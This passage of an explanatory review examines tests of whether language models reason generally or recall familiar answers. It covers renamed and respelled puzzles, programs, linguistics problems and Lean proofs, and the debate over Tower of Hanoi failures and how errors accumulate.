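However, a change in wording may have made the obfuscated puzzles harder. Beyer and Reed replaced "lives next to" with "is on the left or right of". They meant immediately to the left or right, but their prompt doesn't explain this. They note that the GPT models often read such clues as "somewhere to the left". On that reading, four clues of the Einstein puzzle are true of any arrangement, and the puzzle has more than one solution.

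The team did test the new wording with the original items, and the GPT models still did well. But a model that recognises the Norwegian and the blue house can recall the solution without interpreting the clues, so the ambiguity would matter only once those items were removed. Repeating the test with "left or right of" defined in the prompt would remove the doubt.

### Clauses that a program can check

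Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, avoided doubtful rewritings by generating the logic first and the sentences second. Each problem is a list of clauses that join two statements with "or", and the model has to decide whether all the clauses can be true together. Here is a small example, based on one in the paper and put in terms of party guests:

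1. Ann stays away or Bob stays away.
2. Bob comes or Cal comes.
3. Cal stays away or Ann stays away.
4. Ann comes or Dee comes.
5. Dee stays away or Eve stays away.
6. Eve comes or Ann comes.

If one half of a clause is false, the other half must be true. So if Ann comes, Bob stays away, which means that Cal comes, which means that Ann stays away. But if Ann stays away, Dee comes, so Eve stays away, so Ann comes. With $A$ for "Ann comes" and $\neg A$ for "Ann stays away", the whole argument is

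$$A \to \neg B \to C \to \neg A \to D \to \neg E \to A$$

Either assumption about Ann implies its opposite, so no guest list works. A list of two-part clauses is impossible to satisfy exactly when some statement implies its opposite and the opposite implies the statement. A program can check this quickly for thousands of clauses.

This makes it possible to prove that two versions of a problem have the same answer. Each sentence follows a fixed pattern for guests, doors, lit rooms, teams, letters or plain true-or-false statements, and can be turned back into its clause. Reordering the clauses doesn't change the answer, because all of them have to hold. Filler clauses about new people don't change it either, if they can be satisfied separately. None of this depends on a reader's judgement, which seems to be what went wrong in *LogiQAte*.

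The team tested seven open models. The table shows how often four of them recognised that a list was impossible.

| Clauses in the list | Qwen3-Next 80B | GPT-OSS-120B | QwQ-32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 91.7% | 98.3% | 0% |
| 20 | 96.7% | 93.3% | 65.0% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 81.7% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 11.7% |
| 100 | 76.7% | 40.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% |

Llama, the only one of the four that is not a reasoning model, wrongly judged 88.3% of the impossible lists to be possible. This bias also inflated its score on the possible lists. On one kind of possible list, with 100 clauses, it gave the right verdict every time but a working solution only 1.7% of the time. The team therefore also required a solution, which a program could check.

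The six vocabularies produced similar scores, so these models didn't depend much on whether a problem was about guests or doors. Other changes mattered more. Reordering the clauses significantly affected scores on every type of problem, usually lowering them but raising them on one type. Filler significantly lowered scores on the possible lists but not on the impossible ones. When Es-sebbani and colleagues extended a 50-clause list with a copy of itself under new names, the result was about as hard for the models as 100 different clauses, and they rarely detected the repetition.

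Because the versions are equivalent, a faulty answer key can't explain the difference in the models' results, but one version may still be harder than another. Filler makes a list longer, and a person would also find the party puzzle harder if its clauses were out of order. These effects show that the models work less reliably when the presentation is inconvenient, not that they lack a general procedure. The test also can't show that the models retrieve a famous answer, because its problems are new in every vocabulary.

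Scores fell by about 25 percentage points when a language model rewrote each clause as a short paragraph in a detective, spy or heist story, by far the largest effect of wording. Nobody had proved that these rewrites preserved the clauses' logic. In a separate step, a language model checked that each paragraph named the right two characters and described each of them correctly, but not that it still meant "at least one of these is true". Some of the drop may come from paragraphs that lost the "or", and some from the extra reading.

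### Failing only one of the tests

A model that fails altered riddles but passes sound obfuscated tests can work without familiar words, so its problem is that it gives stored answers instead of using a method it has. A model with the opposite results responds to changes in a familiar text but depends on the familiar wording. Kambhampati's theory of approximate retrieval predicts failure on both kinds of test. Success on both is good evidence of a general procedure.

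None of these studies tested models on both altered and obfuscated versions of the same puzzles, so the comparison is indirect. Llama 3.3 70B did poorly on altered riddles, obfuscated grids and the clause problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the altered riddles, and in Corrêa and colleagues' planning test it kept 94% of its score when random strings replaced the names. Riddles and planning are very different, but doing well on both is what one would expect of a model that uses both the details and the structure of a problem.

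The models tested also limit how far the other results apply. The newest model Beyer and Reed tested was DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, the strongest in *LogiQAte* was GPT-5, and Es-sebbani and colleagues used only open models. The collapse on obfuscated zebra puzzles may not hold for newer reasoning models. Fascendini and colleagues tested several models from 2026, and most still looked for tricks that weren't there, at least when they answered without a thinking mode.

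## Linguistics problems, programs and proofs with their symbols replaced

The obfuscated puzzles in the previous section had new names for people, pets and houses, but most of their text was still ordinary English. Other testers have replaced the symbols of an entire system, such as the spelling of a language, the names in a program or the vocabulary of arithmetic. If a model's score then drops, how much that counts against the model depends on how much the original symbols helped in solving the problem. Someone who speaks Italian has an advantage in a puzzle about Italian and loses it when the spelling changes, whereas variable names don't affect a program's output.

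### Respelling a language

Linguistics olympiads are competitions for school students. A typical problem gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations. Contestants work out the rules of the language from these examples and use those rules to translate something new, so they don't need to know the language beforehand.

For *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) respelled the foreign language in each of 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, usually in six different ways. They also removed the language's name and any background that a solver didn't need. Including the originals, this made 6,995 questions. An answer counted only if it was exactly right.

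Swapping letters at random would ruin many of these problems, because their patterns depend on how the letters are pronounced. One problem is about the Turkish ending that means "without", whose vowel depends on the last vowel of the word. The ending is *-siz* after e or i and *-suz* after o or u (Turkish has four more vowels, which work the same way). Speakers round their lips for o and u but not for e and i, and hold the tongue further back for o and u.

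In a miniature problem respelled by this rule, e and o swap places, as do i and u. Each consonant becomes the next one in the cycle v → l → t → d → k → z → s → v.

| Meaning | Turkish | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| house, houseless | ev, evsiz | ol, olvus |
| salt, saltless | tuz, tuzsuz | dis, disvis |
| arm, armless | kol, kolsuz | zet, zetvis |
| tongue, tongueless | dil, ? | kut, ? |

In the Turkish column, o and u take the same ending, so i should take the same ending as e, and the answer is *dilsiz*. In the respelled column, e and i share *-vis*, so u should take the same ending as o, and the answer is *kutvus*. The reasoning is the same, but a model that knows Turkish can answer *dilsiz* without looking at the examples, while knowing Turkish doesn't directly give it *kutvus*.

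If the new spelling had swapped only i and u, e would share an ending with u, and o with i. Those pairs don't sound alike, so a solver would lose the clue that makes the rule natural. Experts in olympiad problems therefore wrote a separate set of permitted swaps for each problem. In one about Somali verbs, for example, t becomes d after certain consonants made in the throat, so those consonants may be swapped only with one another, while t and d stay as they are.

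The experts also kept borrowed words where a solver might need them. For example, many contestants had started solving a problem about Taa, a language of southern Africa, by guessing that *bòkòsè* meant "box".

### Scores on the original and respelled problems

The strongest models scored about 59% on the original problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best on the respelled ones, with 48%, so respelling lowered the leading models' scores by around 11 percentage points. GPT-5 scored 81% on the easiest of five levels and no more than 31% on the hardest.

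More reasoning raised scores substantially. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% on the respelled problems with its thinking mode on and 30% with it off. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 31% at high reasoning effort and 13% at low, although about 17% of its low-effort answers were empty.

Khouja and colleagues tested how much the models could answer from knowledge alone by removing the examples that a solver needs. GPT-4o then got 8% of the original questions right and 2% of the respelled ones. In one case it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. So knowledge of the languages raises scores on the originals, and respelling removes most of that advantage.

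This makes the respelled score a better measure of how well a model can work out rules, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how badly the model reasons. A person who spoke Welsh would also do better on the original than on the respelled version, even if they were good at solving puzzles.

The team also calculated a stricter score that counts only a model's worst result among the versions of each question. GPT-5's score then fell to 29%, which the team takes as evidence that its reasoning is brittle. But any model that makes occasional random mistakes will do badly by this measure. If a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each of six versions, it will solve all six only 26% of the time ($0.8^6$).

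In a small trial with two problems and four models, hints that explained the solution steps raised the average score on the respelled versions from 66% to 76%, so part of the difficulty was finding the rules. Even with the hints, the models got about a quarter of the answers wrong.

### Common and rare languages

If knowledge of a language inflates the original scores, respelling should lower scores most on problems about widely used languages. Scores fell by 59 percentage points on a problem about Japanese and on one about Finnish, and by 57 on one about Italian. Some respellings of problems about Navajo and Tadaksahak, a language of Mali, raised scores.

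Across the whole test, Khouja and colleagues used the number of speakers as a rough substitute for the amount of training text. At the two hardest levels, scores dropped significantly more for languages with more speakers. They suggest that a model guesses when a problem is too hard for it to work out, and that its guesses are better in languages with more training text.

The models might also have seen the original problems and their answers, which are on the olympiad's website. To test this, the team used five problems from 2025 that nobody had yet published online:

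| Model | Original | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 10% | 8% |

Every model still did worse on the respelled versions, and remembered answers can't have been the reason. The size of these drops is very uncertain because there were only five problems.

### Is the new spelling harder to read?

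Respelled words may break into awkward tokens. Khouja and colleagues tested this with Aya 23, a multilingual model with 35 billion weights, by forcing it to read the foreign words letter by letter:

| How the model received the words | Original | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| A dash between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| One token per letter | 5.3% | 3.5% |

Splitting the words did not improve the respelled score, so the team concludes that tokenisation alone doesn't explain the drop. The figures can also be read differently, because splitting the original words lowered the model's score about as much as respelling them did, and with dashes the two versions scored almost the same. Familiar chunks of text clearly helped this model, either because they carried knowledge of the language or because they were easier to process. Aya is also a poor stand-in for GPT-5,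 since it scored under 9% throughout and the team limited its answers to four times the length of the correct one, which left little room for working.

A trial with people provides a better check on difficulty. The team gave 172 English speakers with university degrees one of six easy problems each, half of them in the original spelling and half respelled. The participants spoke only English, so they had almost no knowledge of the problems' languages that respelling could hide. Any drop in their scores should therefore come from the new spelling being harder to work with. They averaged 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the respelled versions.

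After adjusting for which problems people received, the drop was 5.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. The true drop could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about 12 points. The problems were also too hard for many participants, since only half scored above chance.

The paper gives two figures for how much the models lost on the same six problems, 12.8 points in an appendix and 8.6 in the main text. According to the main text, reasoning models lost only about as much as the people did, so their drop on these problems may come entirely from the unfamiliar look of the words. That can't explain the very large drops for Japanese, Finnish and Italian, but it does mean that missing knowledge may not account for every lost point.

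Two International Linguistics Olympiad medallists checked one set of the respelled problems for the trial and found that all of them could be solved by the same steps as the originals. Both already knew the originals and found the new spellings disorienting for that reason. Familiarity with a problem can therefore hinder experts too, at least for a while.

### Unpublished problems and the models of 2026

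The newest models in that test date from 2025. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which had not been published beforehand. The problems kept the ordinary spelling, but their languages (Central Alaskan Yup'ik, Yélî Dnye, Iquito, Sakurabiat and Komnzo) all have very little text online.

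Members of the olympiad's jury graded five systems as they grade contestants, including marks for explaining the rules. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the 70.0 needed for a gold medal, and would have come fourth among 255 contestants. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. The olympiad's problems are meant for the winners of national competitions like the British one, so the best models of 2026 could probably score well above GPT-5's 48% on the respelled test.

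The team also removed the names of the languages and the background information. Seven models' scores changed by between −11.7 and +7.4 percentage points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. This altered the problems less than respelling did, because the words stayed the same. The test was also imprecise. Claude's score fell by an estimated 3.0 points, but the data are consistent with anything from a drop of 15 to a gain of 10.

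Separate questions tested what the models already knew about the languages. GPT 5.6 Sol picked a real word of each language from four options 75% of the time, compared with 52.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. But Claude did much better on the problems themselves, with an automatic score of 75.1 against 52.2. Across nine models, the correlation between knowledge and success was 0.38, below the level of about 0.67 needed for significance with so few models.

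The jury noticed that human contestants tended to build a single compact analysis for the whole problem, while the models often reasoned from one question to the next. This difference bears on whether the models use general procedures. On the Yélî Dnye problem, Gemini explained the colour words with a wrong theory in its early answers and switched to the right one on a later question about how the words were formed. But Sánchez and colleagues had asked for a separate explanation with every question, which would encourage the models to reason this way.

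### What a program does and what it is for

Programs contain names that the programmer chose freely, and a program runs the same way whatever those names are. *When Names Disappear* replaced them throughout two collections of Python programs. ClassEval contains practical code, such as a Minesweeper game, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contest problems.

In one task, models summarised what a program was for. GPT-4o graded each summary against a reference, and the table gives the average scores out of 100.

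| Model | Practical code, original → renamed | Contest code, original → renamed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 → 58.7 | 73.4 → 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 → 66.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

Scores on the practical code fell by 19 points on average. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised the Minesweeper game and explained how a player wins. With new names, it described line by line how the program updates a grid.

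Lower scores for describing programs with their names replaced are weak evidence of shallow understanding, because the names carried information that the rest of the program may lack. A function that multiplies a number by 1.2 has a clear purpose if it is named "add_tax", but if it is named "f", it could just as well enlarge a picture, and reasoning about the code can't settle which. Similarly, a completely accurate description of grid updates can still lose marks against a reference description that mentions Minesweeper.

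Scores on the contest programs fell by only about 3 points, which supports this explanation. Half of their variable names have two characters or fewer, while names in the practical code have about eight, so renaming removed little information. The programs' purpose is also easier to see from the steps, as when a function replaces the letters of a string to make it a palindrome.

### Predicting a program's output

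In the other task, models had to work out what a program returns for a given input. This requires no information from the names in the program, so a general procedure should get the same result with any names it can tell apart.

The team used 96 of the more complex contest programs and 37 practical ones, told the models to reason step by step, and ran each case five times. They tried four kinds of new names:

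- Placeholders such as "var1" and "method2".
- Look-alikes, which are long strings of nearly identical characters.
- Terms from another field, such as "adrenaline" in a program that has nothing to do with medicine.
- Misleading names, such as "compute_max" for a function that adds numbers up.

These are the shares of correct predictions for the contest programs:

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Other field | Misleading |
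|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

All 16 changes are drops, so names do affect how these models follow a program. But misleading names made almost no difference for GPT-4o, and they should have caused the largest drops if the models were simply guessing a function's behaviour from its name.

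The look-alike names, which differ only in their number of characters, did the most harm to every model. They also did the most harm to DeepSeek V3 on the practical code, where they cut its score from 90.0% to 69.3%, while no other kind of name lowered it by more than 4.5 points. A person would lose track of such names too, so these drops are probably due, at least in part, to the difficulty of telling them apart.

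The placeholders make a fairer test, because "var1" and "var2" are easy to tell apart and aren't misleading. With them, DeepSeek V3 lost less than one percentage point on the contest programs, whereas Llama 4 Maverick lost 15. Llama gained 2 points on the 37 practical programs, but a single program accounts for 2.7 points. None of the four models is a reasoning model, so the test doesn't show how much names affect models that write much longer working.

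### Giving the old output for a new input

To look for direct signs of memorisation, the team gave each program a new input that produced a different output, then counted how often a model returned exactly the old input's output. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true and false, because a wrong guess could easily match the old output by chance.

GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick did this most often on the contest programs. Llama did it nine times with the original names, five with look-alikes and three with misleading names. DeepSeek V3 never did it on these programs and did it twice on the practical ones, both times with the original names.

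Ordinary mistakes would rarely produce exactly the old output, so these answers suggest memorisation. There were fewer of them when the names were changed, so the original names apparently helped trigger the memory. But some remained, so a model can also recognise a program from its structure alone.

Memory probably doesn't explain the whole effect of renaming. With look-alike names, Llama's score fell by 24 points, equivalent to 23 programs, but it returned an old output in only nine cases. Nine is the minimum number it had memorised, because it may have memorised others and still followed the new input. DeepSeek V3 showed no sign of memory on the contest programs but still lost 7.5 points there with look-alike names, which also suggests that those names were hard to work with.

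### Arithmetic under other names

Proofs suit this kind of test because renaming their terms doesn't change whether they are valid. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. The Natural Number Game teaches Lean by having players build up arithmetic from the Peano axioms, a short list of basic rules about whole numbers. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) gave five models the game's 68 theorems with all the names and symbols of its arithmetic replaced.

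One of the easiest theorems illustrates the change. S(b) means the number after b, and the symbols in the last column are invented for this example.

| | Original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | a + 0 = a | a ◇ q = a |
| Second rule | a + S(b) = S(a + b) | a ◇ K(b) = K(a ◇ b) |
| To prove | 0 + n = n | q ◇ n = n |

The first rule says that adding 0 on the right changes nothing, but the theorem has the 0 on the left, so it needs a proof. The method is induction, which means proving a statement for the first number and then showing that it passes from each number to the next. In the renamed version, the first rule gives q ◇ q = q. If q ◇ n = n holds for some n, the second rule gives

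$$q \mathbin{◇} K(n) = K(q \mathbin{◇} n) = K(n)$$

so it also holds for the next one. The proof never uses the fact that ◇ is addition.

Li replaced the characters of the names at random, in six stages. At noise level $\lambda$, each character had a probability of

$$P = \lambda^{2.5}$$

of being replaced, with some further characters added or deleted. At level 0.2 this affects about 2% of characters, at 0.8 it affects 57%, and at 1 nothing of the original name is left. Each model received the rules, the theorems already proved and a list of permitted proof steps. It had to write a plan and a proof, and it tried every theorem five times at every level.

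The table gives the probability of differences at least this large between the six levels if the level had no effect. Values below 0.05 count as significant.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.157 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 0.086 | 0.0001 |
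| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Reasoning, for proofs | 0.308 | below 0.0001 |

The two general models lost accuracy, and Li concludes that they relied on matching familiar words. Li also says that the three reasoning models kept the same accuracy, which is a little too strong. If a model solves about half of the theorems, its average over five runs can be off by more than 2 points in either direction by chance, so the test could miss a small drop. GPT-5's result was fairly close to the threshold.

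Even for the general models, faulty reasoning may not be the only cause. A Lean proof must give the exact name of each earlier theorem it uses, and the checker rejects the proof if one character is wrong. Random strings are harder to copy than "add_zero", and the models had no chance to correct an error. Li's results don't distinguish proofs with a bad argument from proofs with a misspelt name.

Copying errors could also explain why partly damaged names sometimes did more harm than completely random ones. Li suggests that the remains of the familiar names distract the models from the structure. A simpler possibility is that a model restores the usual spelling when it copies a name with one odd letter.

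### What the extra time could mean

All five models took longer to respond when the names changed. Li interprets the extra time as time spent reconstructing an unfamiliar system. If so, the reasoning models had a method that did not depend on the names, but they needed more steps to apply it. This fits the planning tests, where Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer working after the renaming and kept most of its score.

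However, response time is a crude measure of reasoning. Random strings take up more tokens, so even the same proof takes longer to write. GPT-4o slowed down too, although it doesn't reason at length before it answers, so the length of the strings may account for some of the delay in every model. Counting the steps of the working instead of the seconds would help to separate the effect of string length from that of extra reasoning.

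The models may also have used the extra time to recognise the original system. The renamed version still has a starting element, a next element and an operation defined by two short rules, a combination found in many textbooks. Once a model identifies ◇ as addition, it can recall the usual proof and translate it into the new symbols. QwQ-32B similarly recognised Blocksworld when random strings replaced its usual names.

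Li acknowledges this risk but reports that no model mentioned the Peano axioms or tried to translate the terms back. This is only weak evidence in GPT-5's case, because OpenAI doesn't show users the model's full reasoning. GPT-5 could recognise addition in the hidden part and leave it out of the plan it submits.

The proofs would still have some value if the model recognised addition, since the checker accepts only valid ones and the model must translate each step correctly. But the test would not show how models reason in a truly unfamiliar system, which is what Li wanted to measure and why Li recommends new axioms. Suppose, for instance, that the second rule above became a ◇ K(b) = K(K(a ◇ b)). The system would still look like addition in disguise, but q ◇ n = n would now be false for every n except q. A model that relied on its memory of addition would try to use a theorem that no longer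 holds.

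## The Tower of Hanoi at growing sizes

A general procedure should work at any size, just as column addition works for numbers of any length. A tester can therefore check for one by making a puzzle bigger while keeping its names, rules and wording the same. The best-known test of this kind uses the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs, the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

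To move $n$ disks from peg A to peg C, a solver moves the top $n-1$ disks to peg B, moves the largest disk to C, and then moves the other $n-1$ disks onto it. The solver moves each smaller stack the same way. With three disks, where 1 is the smallest, the moves are 1 to C, 2 to B, 1 to B, 3 to C, 1 to A, 2 to C and 1 to C.

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. That makes 7 moves for 3 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 1,048,575 for 20. The individual moves don't get harder. The smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered turn, always one peg further round in the same direction, and on every even-numbered turn only one legal move leaves it in place.

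### Apple's four puzzles

A team at Apple that included the lead researcher of GSM-Symbolic used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, increased the size of each puzzle until the models failed:

| Puzzle | Task at size $n$ | Size at which reasoning models mostly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks to another peg | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
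| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a line with one gap | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Merge two stacks of blocks in a set order | About 30 blocks |

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, compared DeepSeek-R1 with V3, its ordinary counterpart, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 answers per model at each size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens, but no tools. A program replayed the moves, and a single illegal move failed the answer. Solutions did not have to be the shortest possible.

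On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and wrote less. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on large ones.

The reasoning models wrote longer working as the puzzles grew, until their accuracy approached zero. Their working then became shorter, although most answers were far below the token limit. This effect was strongest in o3-mini.

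When the team added pseudocode for the recursive method to the prompt, the models still failed at about the same number of disks. Pseudocode did not help with Checker Jumping either, but that result is weaker evidence. The pseudocode for that puzzle tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have had to search for the solution.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, writing in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), took the results as further evidence that reasoning models can't reliably reason beyond their training distribution.

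### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he credits mostly to Claude Opus, that the longest solutions don't fit into a model's output. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped their results for more than 12 disks.

The objection doesn't explain the failures at 8 disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, but argues that models shorten their answers anyway. In one rerun, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. This may account for some incomplete answers, but cutting a list short shouldn't introduce illegal moves. In Apple's test, the first wrong move in a 10-disk solution typically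 came within about the first 100 moves.

Two reruns also suggest that the output limit is not the main cause. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no Tower of Hanoi answer reached its 30,000-token limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Its output per request also shrank on the largest puzzles, although no request required a long list of moves, so avoiding long answers can't fully explain the shrinking effort.

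### Impossible crossings

Lawsen's second objection is correct. In Apple's larger River Crossing puzzles, the boat held three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs. The original paper counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed them from the revised version, but pointed out that most models had already failed the solvable puzzle with three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable river-crossing puzzles. It had little trouble when the boat held two people, which limits solvable puzzles to three pairs, and it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The 100-pair puzzle is easier than its size suggests because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings but only two kinds of trip. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a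 boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work and no simple pattern produces them.

Apple also observed that Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong by about the fourth move of a river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger crossings, which would mean that Claude failed because it had seen too few in training. But crossings with 100 pairs must be much rarer on the web than crossings with five, and Gemini did better on them. The amount of search that a puzzle requires fits this result better. Lawsen similarly notes that the right move in the Tower of Hanoi is always easy to work out, however long the solution.

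### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for reliable statistics, but the result is plausible because this program is a standard textbook exercise.

The result doesn't show that the models can reason, because a model can recall the program without understanding it, and a computer then carries out every move. Shojaee and colleagues give this as their reason for not allowing tools. The result does show that the models had a correct general procedure available in some form, so their failures when listing the moves don't come from lacking a method. It also makes the finding about supplied pseudocode less surprising, since the pseudocode gave the models a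 procedure they already had.

After these replies, Apple's results for more than 12 disks and for six or more pairs no longer count as evidence. The other failures remain, including the collapse at around 8 disks, the shrinking effort and the lack of benefit from the recursive pseudocode. But the models tested date from early 2025, so their failures don't establish a lasting barrier. Gemini 3 Pro has since written valid Blocksworld plans of several hundred steps in one answer. It is still unclear whether a model that fails at 8 disks lacks a general procedure or has one and makes mistakes carrying it out.

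### How small errors add up

Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of getting all $s$ moves right is $p^s$. At 99.9% accuracy, a solution for 10 disks succeeds about 36% of the time, because

$$0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36$$

The table shows how quickly the chance of success falls as the stack grows:

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
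|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

A sudden collapse in accuracy does not prove that a model has reached the limit of its method. If the error rate per move is constant, each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, because it roughly doubles the number of moves. A 50% chance becomes 25%, then 6%, then less than 0.5%. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and collapsed at 9 disks. An error rate of about 0.7% per move would give the same 18.2% at 8 disks and only 3% at 9, where a set of 25 answers would have about a 40% chance of containing no correct solution.

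Accumulating errors could also explain the early mistakes in long solutions. At 99% accuracy per move, the first mistake comes after about 100 moves on average, however long the full solution is. The early mistakes are therefore evidence only against the output limit as an explanation.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether R1 collapsed because it chose tokens partly at random. When they removed the randomness, R1 collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9. This shows that randomness wasn't the main cause, but a model that always picks the most likely token can still pick a wrong one.

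Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round to find the longest task that a model can complete with a success rate of $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy it can complete 693 steps with the same chance of success, and at 99.99% it can complete 6,931. Making a tenth as many errors therefore allows a task ten times as long. In the Tower of Hanoi, this means only three or four more disks, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A large improvement in reliability therefore looks small when measured in disks.

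### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that a model never corrects itself. Apple's results conflict with the first assumption. Claude made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both.

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number, and then named one word at a time. The model had to add that word's number to a running total. If "apple" stands for 31 and "chair" for −12, the total after both is 19. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B without written working, made it through 15 steps without an error in fewer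 than half of its runs.

The researchers then edited the conversation record so that some of the model's earlier totals were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at its hundredth step, though it could have processed each new word correctly regardless of earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. For a model trained to predict text, another mistake is a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models with a thinking mode did not, even when every earlier total was wrong.

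Reasoning models could also handle far more steps in a single answer. Without written working, even very large models couldn't add more than six numbers. GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures don't carry over directly to the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add numbers in any order, but each disk move depends on the earlier ones.

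Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models in Apple's study had the right plan but failed to execute it, since they followed it correctly for many moves. This is plausible for the Tower of Hanoi but less convincing for river crossings, where the models went wrong almost at once.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different account of how errors build up. They found that the formula for independent errors fits real results badly. In their model, small inaccuracies in how a network attends to earlier tokens accumulate over the whole text, and the output goes wrong once their total crosses a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

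$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $r$ measures the noise. Compare two models that both succeed half of the time at 100 steps. With independent errors, the success rate is 71% at 50 steps and 25% at 200. With this formula it is 94% and 16%, so the model looks almost perfect for longer and then fails more abruptly, without any change of method.

The full formula has two adjustable numbers. It fitted most of the results from two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1 on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, but failed completely in one case. A good fit is only modest evidence for the mechanism, because other curves that start flat and then fall steeply might fit equally well. Raju and Netrapalli got comparable fits when they assumed that the inaccuracies build up more slowly.

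### A million moves in separate calls

If failures come from accumulated errors, catching each error as it happens should prevent the failures. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with a system called MAKER. It solved the 20-disk puzzle using GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI, and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

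MAKER starts a fresh call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. An outside program discards answers that are too long or wrongly formatted, because these often contain errors. It keeps calling the model until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then puts the new position in the prompt for the next move.

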